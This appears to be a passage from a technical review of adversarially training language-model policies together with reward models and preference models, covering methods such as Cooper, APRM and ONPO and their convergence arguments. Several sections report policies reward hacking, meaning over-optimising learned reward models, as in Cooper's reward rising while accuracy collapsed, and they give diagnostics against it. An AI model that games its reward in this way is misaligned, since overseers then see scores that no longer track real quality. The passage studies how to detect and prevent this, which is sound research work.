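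R-AIRL instead counts a policy answer as good if its final result agrees with the expert's. The bad examples are policy answers that disagree, plus expert answers with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a swapped sign. With a 3B model on GSM8K, labelling by agreement raised accuracy from 31% to 56%, a much larger effect than any from clipping. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the deliberate errors added. Comparing final answers with an expert's is a check of correctness, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers. The method needs tasks with short answers that a program can compare.

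Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *rePIRL*. Their reward model scores each reasoning step and learns from solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After finding adversarial training unstable in early experiments, they added the policy's correct solutions to the expert data and used only its failed ones as negatives.

With a 3B policy, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 33.5% with this rule and 31.7% without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on true outcomes, with no learned reward model, also scored 31.7%. But most of the gain comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On MinervaMath, the version without the rule did better, by 31.6% to 27.2%. The evidence that the rule stabilises training is therefore weaker here than in R-AIRL.

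In these runs, the policy also received a true reward for correct final answers, weighted 20 times as heavily as the learned reward. This steadies training regardless of what the reward model outputs. Training took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 hours for the same method without a learned reward model.

The methods differ in which model learns faster. R-AIRL updates the critic three times per policy update, at twice the policy's learning rate. RARO gives the critic eight times the policy's weight in the loss on DeepMath, but equal weight on Countdown. Wu and colleagues set the reward model's learning rate about 17 times lower than the policy's, which is less of a problem when most of the reward comes from a ground-truth check.

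### Refreshing a reward model with checked examples

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) begins with the failure of a frozen reward model. The reward model was given a reference solution with each answer, and it judged 89.4% of maths answers correctly on a standard test, more than larger models of its kind. A 1.5B policy still learned to exploit it. Around step 120, the policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 while its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 58% to below 52%. It finished at 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training. The final scores across five benchmarks average 29.2%, although the paper reports 38.91%. This is over-optimisation, since only the policy was learning.

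Cooper updates the reward model at every training step. A rule-based program checks the policy's answers and picks one that it marks correct. A second language model rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, and the program checks that the result is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

The program suits the first job well. On test data, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct (96%), although it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. It is less reliable for the second job, because only 72% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The instruction to write a wrong answer presumably prevents most cases where the program rejects a correct one.

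With Cooper, the policy's reward stayed near 0.5 and the reward model's accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The policy's average accuracy reached 58.0%, compared with 57.5% when the rule-based program alone supplied the reward. A second policy showed the same half-point difference. Cooper prevents the collapse, but where a reliable program exists, most of the benefit comes from the program.

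Cooper trains its reward model to rate the policy's correct answers highly. Lowering the policy's score doesn't help the reward model meet that objective, so this isn't a min-max game. Cooper's steady training is evidence that fresh, reliable labels prevent over-optimisation, but not that two networks with opposing objectives can train together without cycling.

### Training against a pessimistic preference model

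P3O, the pessimistic method of Gupta and colleagues, does train the policy against an opponent, a preference model that moves against the policy's current choices. Earlier pessimistic methods had trouble when the data had systematic gaps, partly because preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). Gupta and colleagues therefore compare the policy only with competitors that give answers the data cover, and they proved that the ideal solution is preferable to any of these competitors. The practical algorithm optimises an approximation to that objective.

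In tests on summaries and general assistance, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, P3O and a simpler version with a reward model improved quickly and did not get worse with further training. Two standard methods, REINFORCE and DPO, needed a strong KL penalty to avoid over-optimisation and levelled off at lower quality. A method that plays two policies against each other under a fixed preference model matched P3O on assistance, but with much longer answers. Such comparisons should account for length, since an automated judge may share the reward model's bias towards long answers.

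### A working procedure

A useful first check is a measure of quality that neither model trains on, such as checked final answers or human grades on a fixed set of questions. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so smaller swings are weak evidence of a real change. If a true verifier exists for even part of the task, it helps to train the policy against that verifier briefly. A decline that also appears there comes from a fault in the general training set-up, as in the 3B Countdown runs.

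Train the reward model alone first, for a few hundred steps, then log these at regular intervals:

- the policy's average reward, and how much rewards differ within each group of answers
- the reward model's accuracy on current pairs, and its share of ties
- its accuracy on wrong answers saved from earlier in training
- answer length, distance from the reference model, and the policy's entropy (how varied its choices of words are)

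A drop in entropy has to be judged against a comparison run, because entropy falls in healthy training too. In Wu and colleagues' 4B model, it fell from about 0.80 to 0.11, close to the 0.12 reached with true rewards alone. It fell to 0.028 under a method that rewards the model's own confidence.

The average reward is hard to interpret when the reward model keeps changing. It is more informative to save five checkpoints of each model and score every saved policy with every saved reward model. With 100 questions, that takes 2,500 scores. If an older reward model detects mistakes in the latest policy's answers that the latest reward model misses, the reward model has lost an ability it had earlier in training.

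| Pattern | Likely fault | First remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward climbs towards its maximum while measured quality falls | Over-optimisation | Return to the best checkpoint and update the reward model on checked pairs | New labels, or a rule-based checker and a model to write wrong answers |
| Rewards swing and accuracy on saved wrong answers falls | Forgetting | Draw half of the critic's prompts from all past answers | Storage, and fewer prompts about current answers |
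| Rewards swing but accuracy on saved wrong answers holds | Rotation or new tricks | Raise the KL weight β | No extra computation, but the policy may learn more slowly |
| Nearly every verdict is a tie | The critic can't tell the answers apart | Return to an earlier checkpoint, add replay, and let the critic reason before its verdict | Longer critic outputs |
| Critic accuracy nears 50% but measured quality doesn't rise | The reward no longer tracks the task | Label answers by correctness instead of by source, and score whole answers instead of tokens | Final answers that a program can compare |
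| The critic is almost always right and the policy's rewards are all near zero | The critic is too far ahead | Give the critic fewer updates or less weight in the loss | None, but the critic adapts more slowly |

A tie share of 70% was normal in RARO, so the warning sign is a continued rise towards 100%. Critic accuracy near 50% is also ambiguous, because either a perfect imitation of the expert or a failed critic would produce it. Only the separate measure of quality can distinguish the two.

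When rewards swing, freezing the reward model for a short run is a good first test because it takes little compute. If the swings continue, the cause is in the policy's own training, and neither replay nor a change to the critic is likely to help. If they stop, the retest on saved wrong answers shows whether to start with replay or with damping. It is best to change one thing at a time and to repeat the run with a different random seed before crediting the remedy, because a pair that swings can look settled for a while by chance.

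## Optimistic updates tried on language models

APRM (adversarially trained process reward models) appears to be the only published project that uses optimistic updates to train a language model and a reward model against each other. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one against a generator that writes faulty steps. Their goal was to produce the reward model, and the generator only supplied hard examples for training it.

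### How APRM works

Both networks start from Llama-3.1-8B and learn from MATH, a set of problems with worked solutions. The generator rewrites a correct step from a solution, and the reward model predicts whether the new step is correct. A rule-based program supplies the true label by comparing the new step with the original.

| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
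|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Faulty | Incorrect | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs in the four rows sum to 0, 1, 0 and −2. These sums can't be written as a term that depends only on the generator plus a term that depends only on the reward model, so the game is general-sum. But on faulty steps, the reward model's payoff is 1 minus twice the generator's. Halving the reward model's payoff would make the two players exact opponents, and would only rescale the reward model's gradient. So once the generator has learned to write only faulty steps, the game is close to a min-max game, and the two models' parameters can rotate.

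The game as formally defined has a trivial solution. The generator always gets a higher payoff for a faulty step than for a correct one, so it writes only faulty steps, and the reward model can reject everything. Training avoids this because half of the reward model's examples are correct steps from the worked solutions, which are not part of the formal game. The other half are steps from current and past generators, a form of replay.

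The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem about rolling a die twice, it miscounted the odd faces at step 500. By step 3,000 it found the right probabilities in the two possible cases, 2/6 and 1/6, but weighted them equally and got 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because the second case is twice as likely as the first.

The finished reward model still missed some errors, such as theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing such errors. The labelling program might also mark a valid step as faulty for taking a different route, since one of its checks is whether the new step is algebraically equivalent to the original. The generator would then earn a point for correct reasoning.

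Both networks train with PPO and optimistic updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. Each has a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, and both terms have a weight of 0.01. One network takes five gradient steps while the other stays frozen, and then they swap.

### What the ablation measured

Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to guide a separate solver, which could try each step up to five times. They then removed parts of the training method and measured GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy as the solver.

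| Version | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| No entropy bonus | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% |
| No optimism | 84.6% | 67.9% | 83.7% |
| Neither | 83.6% | 67.2% | 82.8% |

Removing optimism lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points on all three benchmarks. On a test of 500 maths problems, a drop of 6.4 points is about three standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. Differences between training runs could still explain it, because Juneja and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also don't state which optimiser replaced the optimistic one. If the replacement used different momentum or scaled its steps differently, the comparison also measured the effects of those changes.

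In the table, optimism added 6.4 points on MATH with the entropy bonus and 2.8 without it. This doesn't fit the usual explanation for why optimism helps. An entropy bonus adds curvature, which damps rotation, so optimism should matter more without the bonus. The ablation includes final accuracies but not the players' rewards over time, so we can't tell whether the run without optimism cycled.

The effect is also large for such a small learning rate. Suppose each weight update acts like a step of η = 0.001 in the xy game, and the penalty and bonus together give each player a curvature of 0.02. The curvature would then shrink the squared distance from the solution by 0.004% per step, and optimism would add only about 0.0002 percentage points to that. Real networks may be coupled much more strongly, but based on this calculation, damping is a doubtful explanation for a six-point gain.

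Some of the averages in the paper also don't match their rows. In the ablation, the printed average for full APRM is 85.2%, while its three scores average 84.7%. Giving JEEBench slightly less weight would explain this and the other three rows. No weighting explains the main results with Gemma-3-27B as the solver, where the comparison is with ReST-MCTS, a reward model trained on data from a tree search:

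| Reward model | Mean of the five scores | Printed average |
|---|---|---|
| APRM | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| ReST-MCTS | 79.9% | 72.6% |

APRM's largest lead on any one benchmark is 6.4 points, so no weighted average could produce the printed lead of 12.6. Across the four solvers, APRM's average lead calculated from the individual scores is 2.3 points, but Juneja and colleagues report 3.4.

The reward model also helped train another model. With a reward for correct final answers alone, Gemma-3-12B reached 80.0% on MATH500. Adding scores from ReST-MCTS raised this to 83.0%, and adding scores from APRM raised it to 86.8%. These results support the adversarial method as a whole, but they don't show how much the optimistic updates contributed.

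### The gap in the convergence argument

Juneja and colleagues argue that optimistic updates converge to a unique Nash equilibrium at a linear rate. Their argument starts from the penalties, which make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own policy. They infer that the whole game is strongly monotone, and then apply a standard theorem. The inference is valid for min-max games but can fail in general-sum ones. Consider two players with the losses

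L₁ = x²/2 + 10xy

L₂ = y²/2 + 10xy.

Each loss is strongly convex in its player's own variable, and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. The joint gradient is F = (x + 10y, y + 10x). At z = (1, −1) it equals (−9, 9), so F(z)·z = −18. This product cannot be negative in a monotone game whose solution is (0, 0), so the game is not monotone. With η = 0.01, optimistic steps starting at (1, −1) soon increase the distance from the equilibrium by almost 10% per step.

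Changing the second loss to y²/2 − 10xy makes the players opponents. The coupling terms then cancel, and F(z)·z = x² + y², as the argument requires.

APRM's players are much closer to being opponents than the players in this example, but their coupling terms don't fully cancel. A correct step lowers the generator's payoff by 1 whatever the reward model's verdict, while the reward model's payoff depends on both the step and the verdict. No single rescaling can fix the payoffs for both faulty and correct steps, and penalties with a weight of 0.01 add little curvature to compensate.

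The known guarantees for general-sum games are weaker. Cai, Luo and colleagues cite proofs that under optimistic multiplicative weights, each player's total regret grows only as a power of log T, where T is the number of rounds. Each player then does almost as well as it would have with its best fixed strategy, but the players need not approach a Nash equilibrium.

Even in a strongly monotone game, the theorem would not predict the result of the ablation. It requires η ≤ μ/L², where μ measures how strongly monotone the game is and L bounds how fast the gradient changes. A plain simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by at most

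1 − 2ημ + η²L²,

which is below 1 for any η below 2μ/L². Plain steps therefore converge at every step size that the theorem covers.

The argument is also about policies, which are lists of probabilities, whereas training changes weights. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no set of weights that produces the equilibrium policies, and say they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

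The schedule also departs from the theorem, which assumes that both players move at every step. Here each player stays frozen while the other takes five steps, so its last gradient is a poor guess for its next one when it resumes. The same problem occurs with extra discriminator steps in a GAN.

Updating each player in blocks of several steps doesn't necessarily remove the damping. In the xy game with η = 0.1, one block of five optimistic steps for each player reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 10%, and so do five alternating rounds of one step each. But this calculation assumes that gradients change linearly with the opponent's position. In a network, that assumption becomes less reliable the more steps one player takes before the other responds.

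### Why cyclic preferences call for an equilibrium

Researchers have more often tested optimistic methods on games between two language-model policies. A fixed preference model compares the policies' answers, and each policy is trained to win as many comparisons as possible.

These games are useful when preferences are circular. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. No set of scores can represent this, because B would have to score above A, C above B, and A above C.

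If people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks C first, because C wins 55% of its comparisons overall. A policy trained on that score would always answer C and would lose to A 80% of the time. Collecting new comparisons doesn't fix this, because whichever answer the policy favours, another beats it. Liu and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers. The policy kept moving from almost always giving one answer to almost always giving another.

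The equilibrium policy answers A with probability 4/11, B with probability 3/11 and C with probability 4/11. Every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons against this mixture. In any such game, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy.

The two policies' win rates sum to 1, so this is a min-max game. It is also symmetric, so one policy can play both sides. In mirror descent, the standard method, each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(η × its win rate against the current policy) and then rescales the probabilities. Near the equilibrium of the three-answer game with η = 1, mirror descent circles the equilibrium about once every 30 steps and moves about 2.2% farther from it with each step. The optimistic version moves about 2.3% closer per step in the long run, but it stops converging when η exceeds about 2.8.

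A KL penalty can also stop the cycling, but it generally moves the solution. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, INPO, a mirror-descent method with such a penalty, converged to a point other than the equilibrium.

### Methods for preference games

ONPO is the most direct use of optimism. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, keep a helper policy π′ alongside the main one. If r(t) lists each answer's win rate against π(t), the updates are

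π(t) ∝ π′(t) · exp(η r(t−1))

π′(t+1) ∝ π′(t) · exp(η r(t)).

The next main policy, π(t+1), therefore counts the latest win rates twice, as optimistic multiplicative weights does. In practice, the preference model labels sampled answers as winners or losers. Training then raises the log-probability gap between winner and loser towards a target that is η/2 above the gap under π′.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) introduces OMPO, which extends optimistic updates to conversations and step-by-step reasoning. The preference model compares the policies at every turn, and each update uses twice the current win rates minus the previous ones. MPO is the non-optimistic version.

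*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies extragradient steps to the game with a KL penalty. COMAL applies the implicit step from optimisation theory to policies. It repeatedly solves a penalised game and makes each solution the reference for the next, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its starting point.

The table compares each method with its closest relative that uses neither optimism nor an extragradient or implicit step.

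| Method | What is proved | Closest relative | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONPO | Average policy converges at rate 1/T | INPO | AlpacaEval win rate 42.8% v 35.3% from Mistral-7B, 48.6% v 44.2% from Llama-3-8B |
| OMPO | Average policy converges at rate 1/T | MPO | Conversation score 6.78 v 6.73 out of 10; 57.9% each on MATH |
| EGPO | Last policy converges linearly to the solution of the penalised game | Mirror descent | Wins 56–58% of direct comparisons |
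| COMAL | Last policy converges to an exact equilibrium | Mirror descent (iterative IPO) | Wins 55.9% of direct comparisons |

The closest comparison with and without optimism is between OMPO and MPO, and on language models the difference was negligible. Both methods ran for only three iterations there and used the same update in the first, so optimism affected just two updates, too few to damp a cycle. In small simulated grid worlds, OMPO came very close to equilibrium in 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

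ONPO's larger gains are harder to interpret because INPO also has a KL penalty in its game, so the two methods differ in more than the optimistic update. ONPO also doesn't lead on every test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, the Llama-based ONPO model scored 36.4% and INPO scored 37.0%.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is little help for such short runs. For η of at most ½, it bounds the average policy's duality gap by 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose people always prefer A to B, and the initial policy gives A with probability e^(−100), so D = 100. With η = ½, each update multiplies the odds of A by only e^(1/4), so A takes about 400 updates to become as likely as B. The average policy over those 400 updates still has a gap of about 0.99, but the theorem's bound is 0.1.

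A bound of 4D/T would fit this case, but it becomes informative only after more than 4D updates, and D can be in the hundreds for long answers. The experiments also used much larger values of η than the theorem covers, from about 67 to 200 in one test. Training only partly fits the target for each update, so the policy presumably moves less than these values imply, but the theorem doesn't cover partial fitting either.

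The abstract of the NeurIPS version adds a claim that the last policy converges linearly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved a similar result for optimistic multiplicative weights, after a slow initial phase, if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This condition is hard to meet with language models, because any answer that wins less than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium has probability zero in that equilibrium, and most possible strings of text are bad answers. COMAL's theorem needs a similar condition on every answer that the initial policy can give, and it assumes that each penalised game is solved exactly.

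EGPO's guarantee covers noisy updates. The noise adds a fixed error but doesn't change the rate. The guarantee requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 answers and β = 0.1, the guaranteed tenfold reduction takes about 46,000 updates.

The experiments support EGPO more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained a 2B model for ten epochs with each method, and EGPO did better than mirror descent with a similar loss. In their smaller simulations, EGPO's advantage was largest at β = 0.01, and the two methods performed similarly at larger values of β. This fits the pattern in the xy game, where a strong penalty leaves little rotation for a correction to damp. Each EGPO update uses two gradients, so counting only updates understates the computation it needs.

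COMAL's test ran for up to 42 iterations, long enough for differences in stability to appear. Iterative IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind as its answers grew longer. COMAL kept improving for longer than INPO, but it won only 51.3% of comparisons with the best INPO checkpoint, which is within sampling error of an even split on a test of about 800 questions. Liu and colleagues also changed the step size when they updated COMAL's reference policy, so the new reference may not explain all of its later improvement.

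In the EGPO and COMAL experiments, the preference model that guided training also judged the results. The win rates therefore show how well each method optimised for that model's preferences, but not whether people would prefer the answers. ONPO's benchmarks used GPT-4 as a separate judge.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a mirror-descent method with a carefully chosen step size. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) plays the game over a batch of sampled answers when the model receives a prompt, and returns the average policy, which is easy to compute because each policy is a short list of probabilities. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses optimistic updates for four players to allow for uncertainty about preferences. Its guarantee also covers the average iterate, which is harder to use when each iterate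 is a whole language model.

### From a fixed preference model to a learned reward model

Part of this theory applies to joint training. Without a KL penalty, the expert-matching game has the same bilinear form as a preference game if each answer has its own probability and score and the scores are bounded. Optimistic methods then have the same kind of guarantee for the average of all iterates. Here too, a KL penalty and optimism both damp rotation, but the penalty can move the solution.

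The proofs for preference games assume that the table of win rates stays fixed throughout training, so they don't cover a reward model that learns. Such a model can forget what it has learned. The two players are also no longer symmetric, because one writes text and the other scores it, often at different learning rates, so a single policy can't play both roles.

A policy can also over-optimise a fixed preference model, with or without optimistic updates. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) connects this problem to joint training, arguing that when a policy over-optimises its reward model, the updates that raise its reward also find answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. The paper expresses this as a min-max problem in which the policy is trained to expose the reward model's weaknesses, within a KL limit, and the reward model is trained to correct them. This result holds only under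 certain conditions near the current policy. Under those conditions, rotation is possible even though the policy was trained only to raise its reward.

### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would train the same policy and reward model with and without the optimistic correction, using the same replay buffer, penalties, schedule, number of gradient evaluations and base optimiser. The optimiser would preferably be Adam with β₁ = 0, because momentum can cancel the correction. The learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each version, since a shared rate might favour the optimistic one. No such comparison appears to have been published as of December 2026.

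APRM would be a practical place to start, since its training took about 72 GPU-hours. After tuning, five runs of each version would take about 720 GPU-hours. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two versions' average accuracies would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Five runs each would be enough to detect an effect as large as the six points in the original ablation, but detecting a two-point effect would take more.

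A second pair of runs with weaker penalties and one step per player would test optimistic updates where, in theory, they are most likely to help. Saved checkpoints would help explain any gain. If optimism works by damping rotation, the plain runs should return to earlier kinds of error, and the optimistic runs should do so less. If neither version cycles but the optimistic one still scores higher, the gain has another cause.
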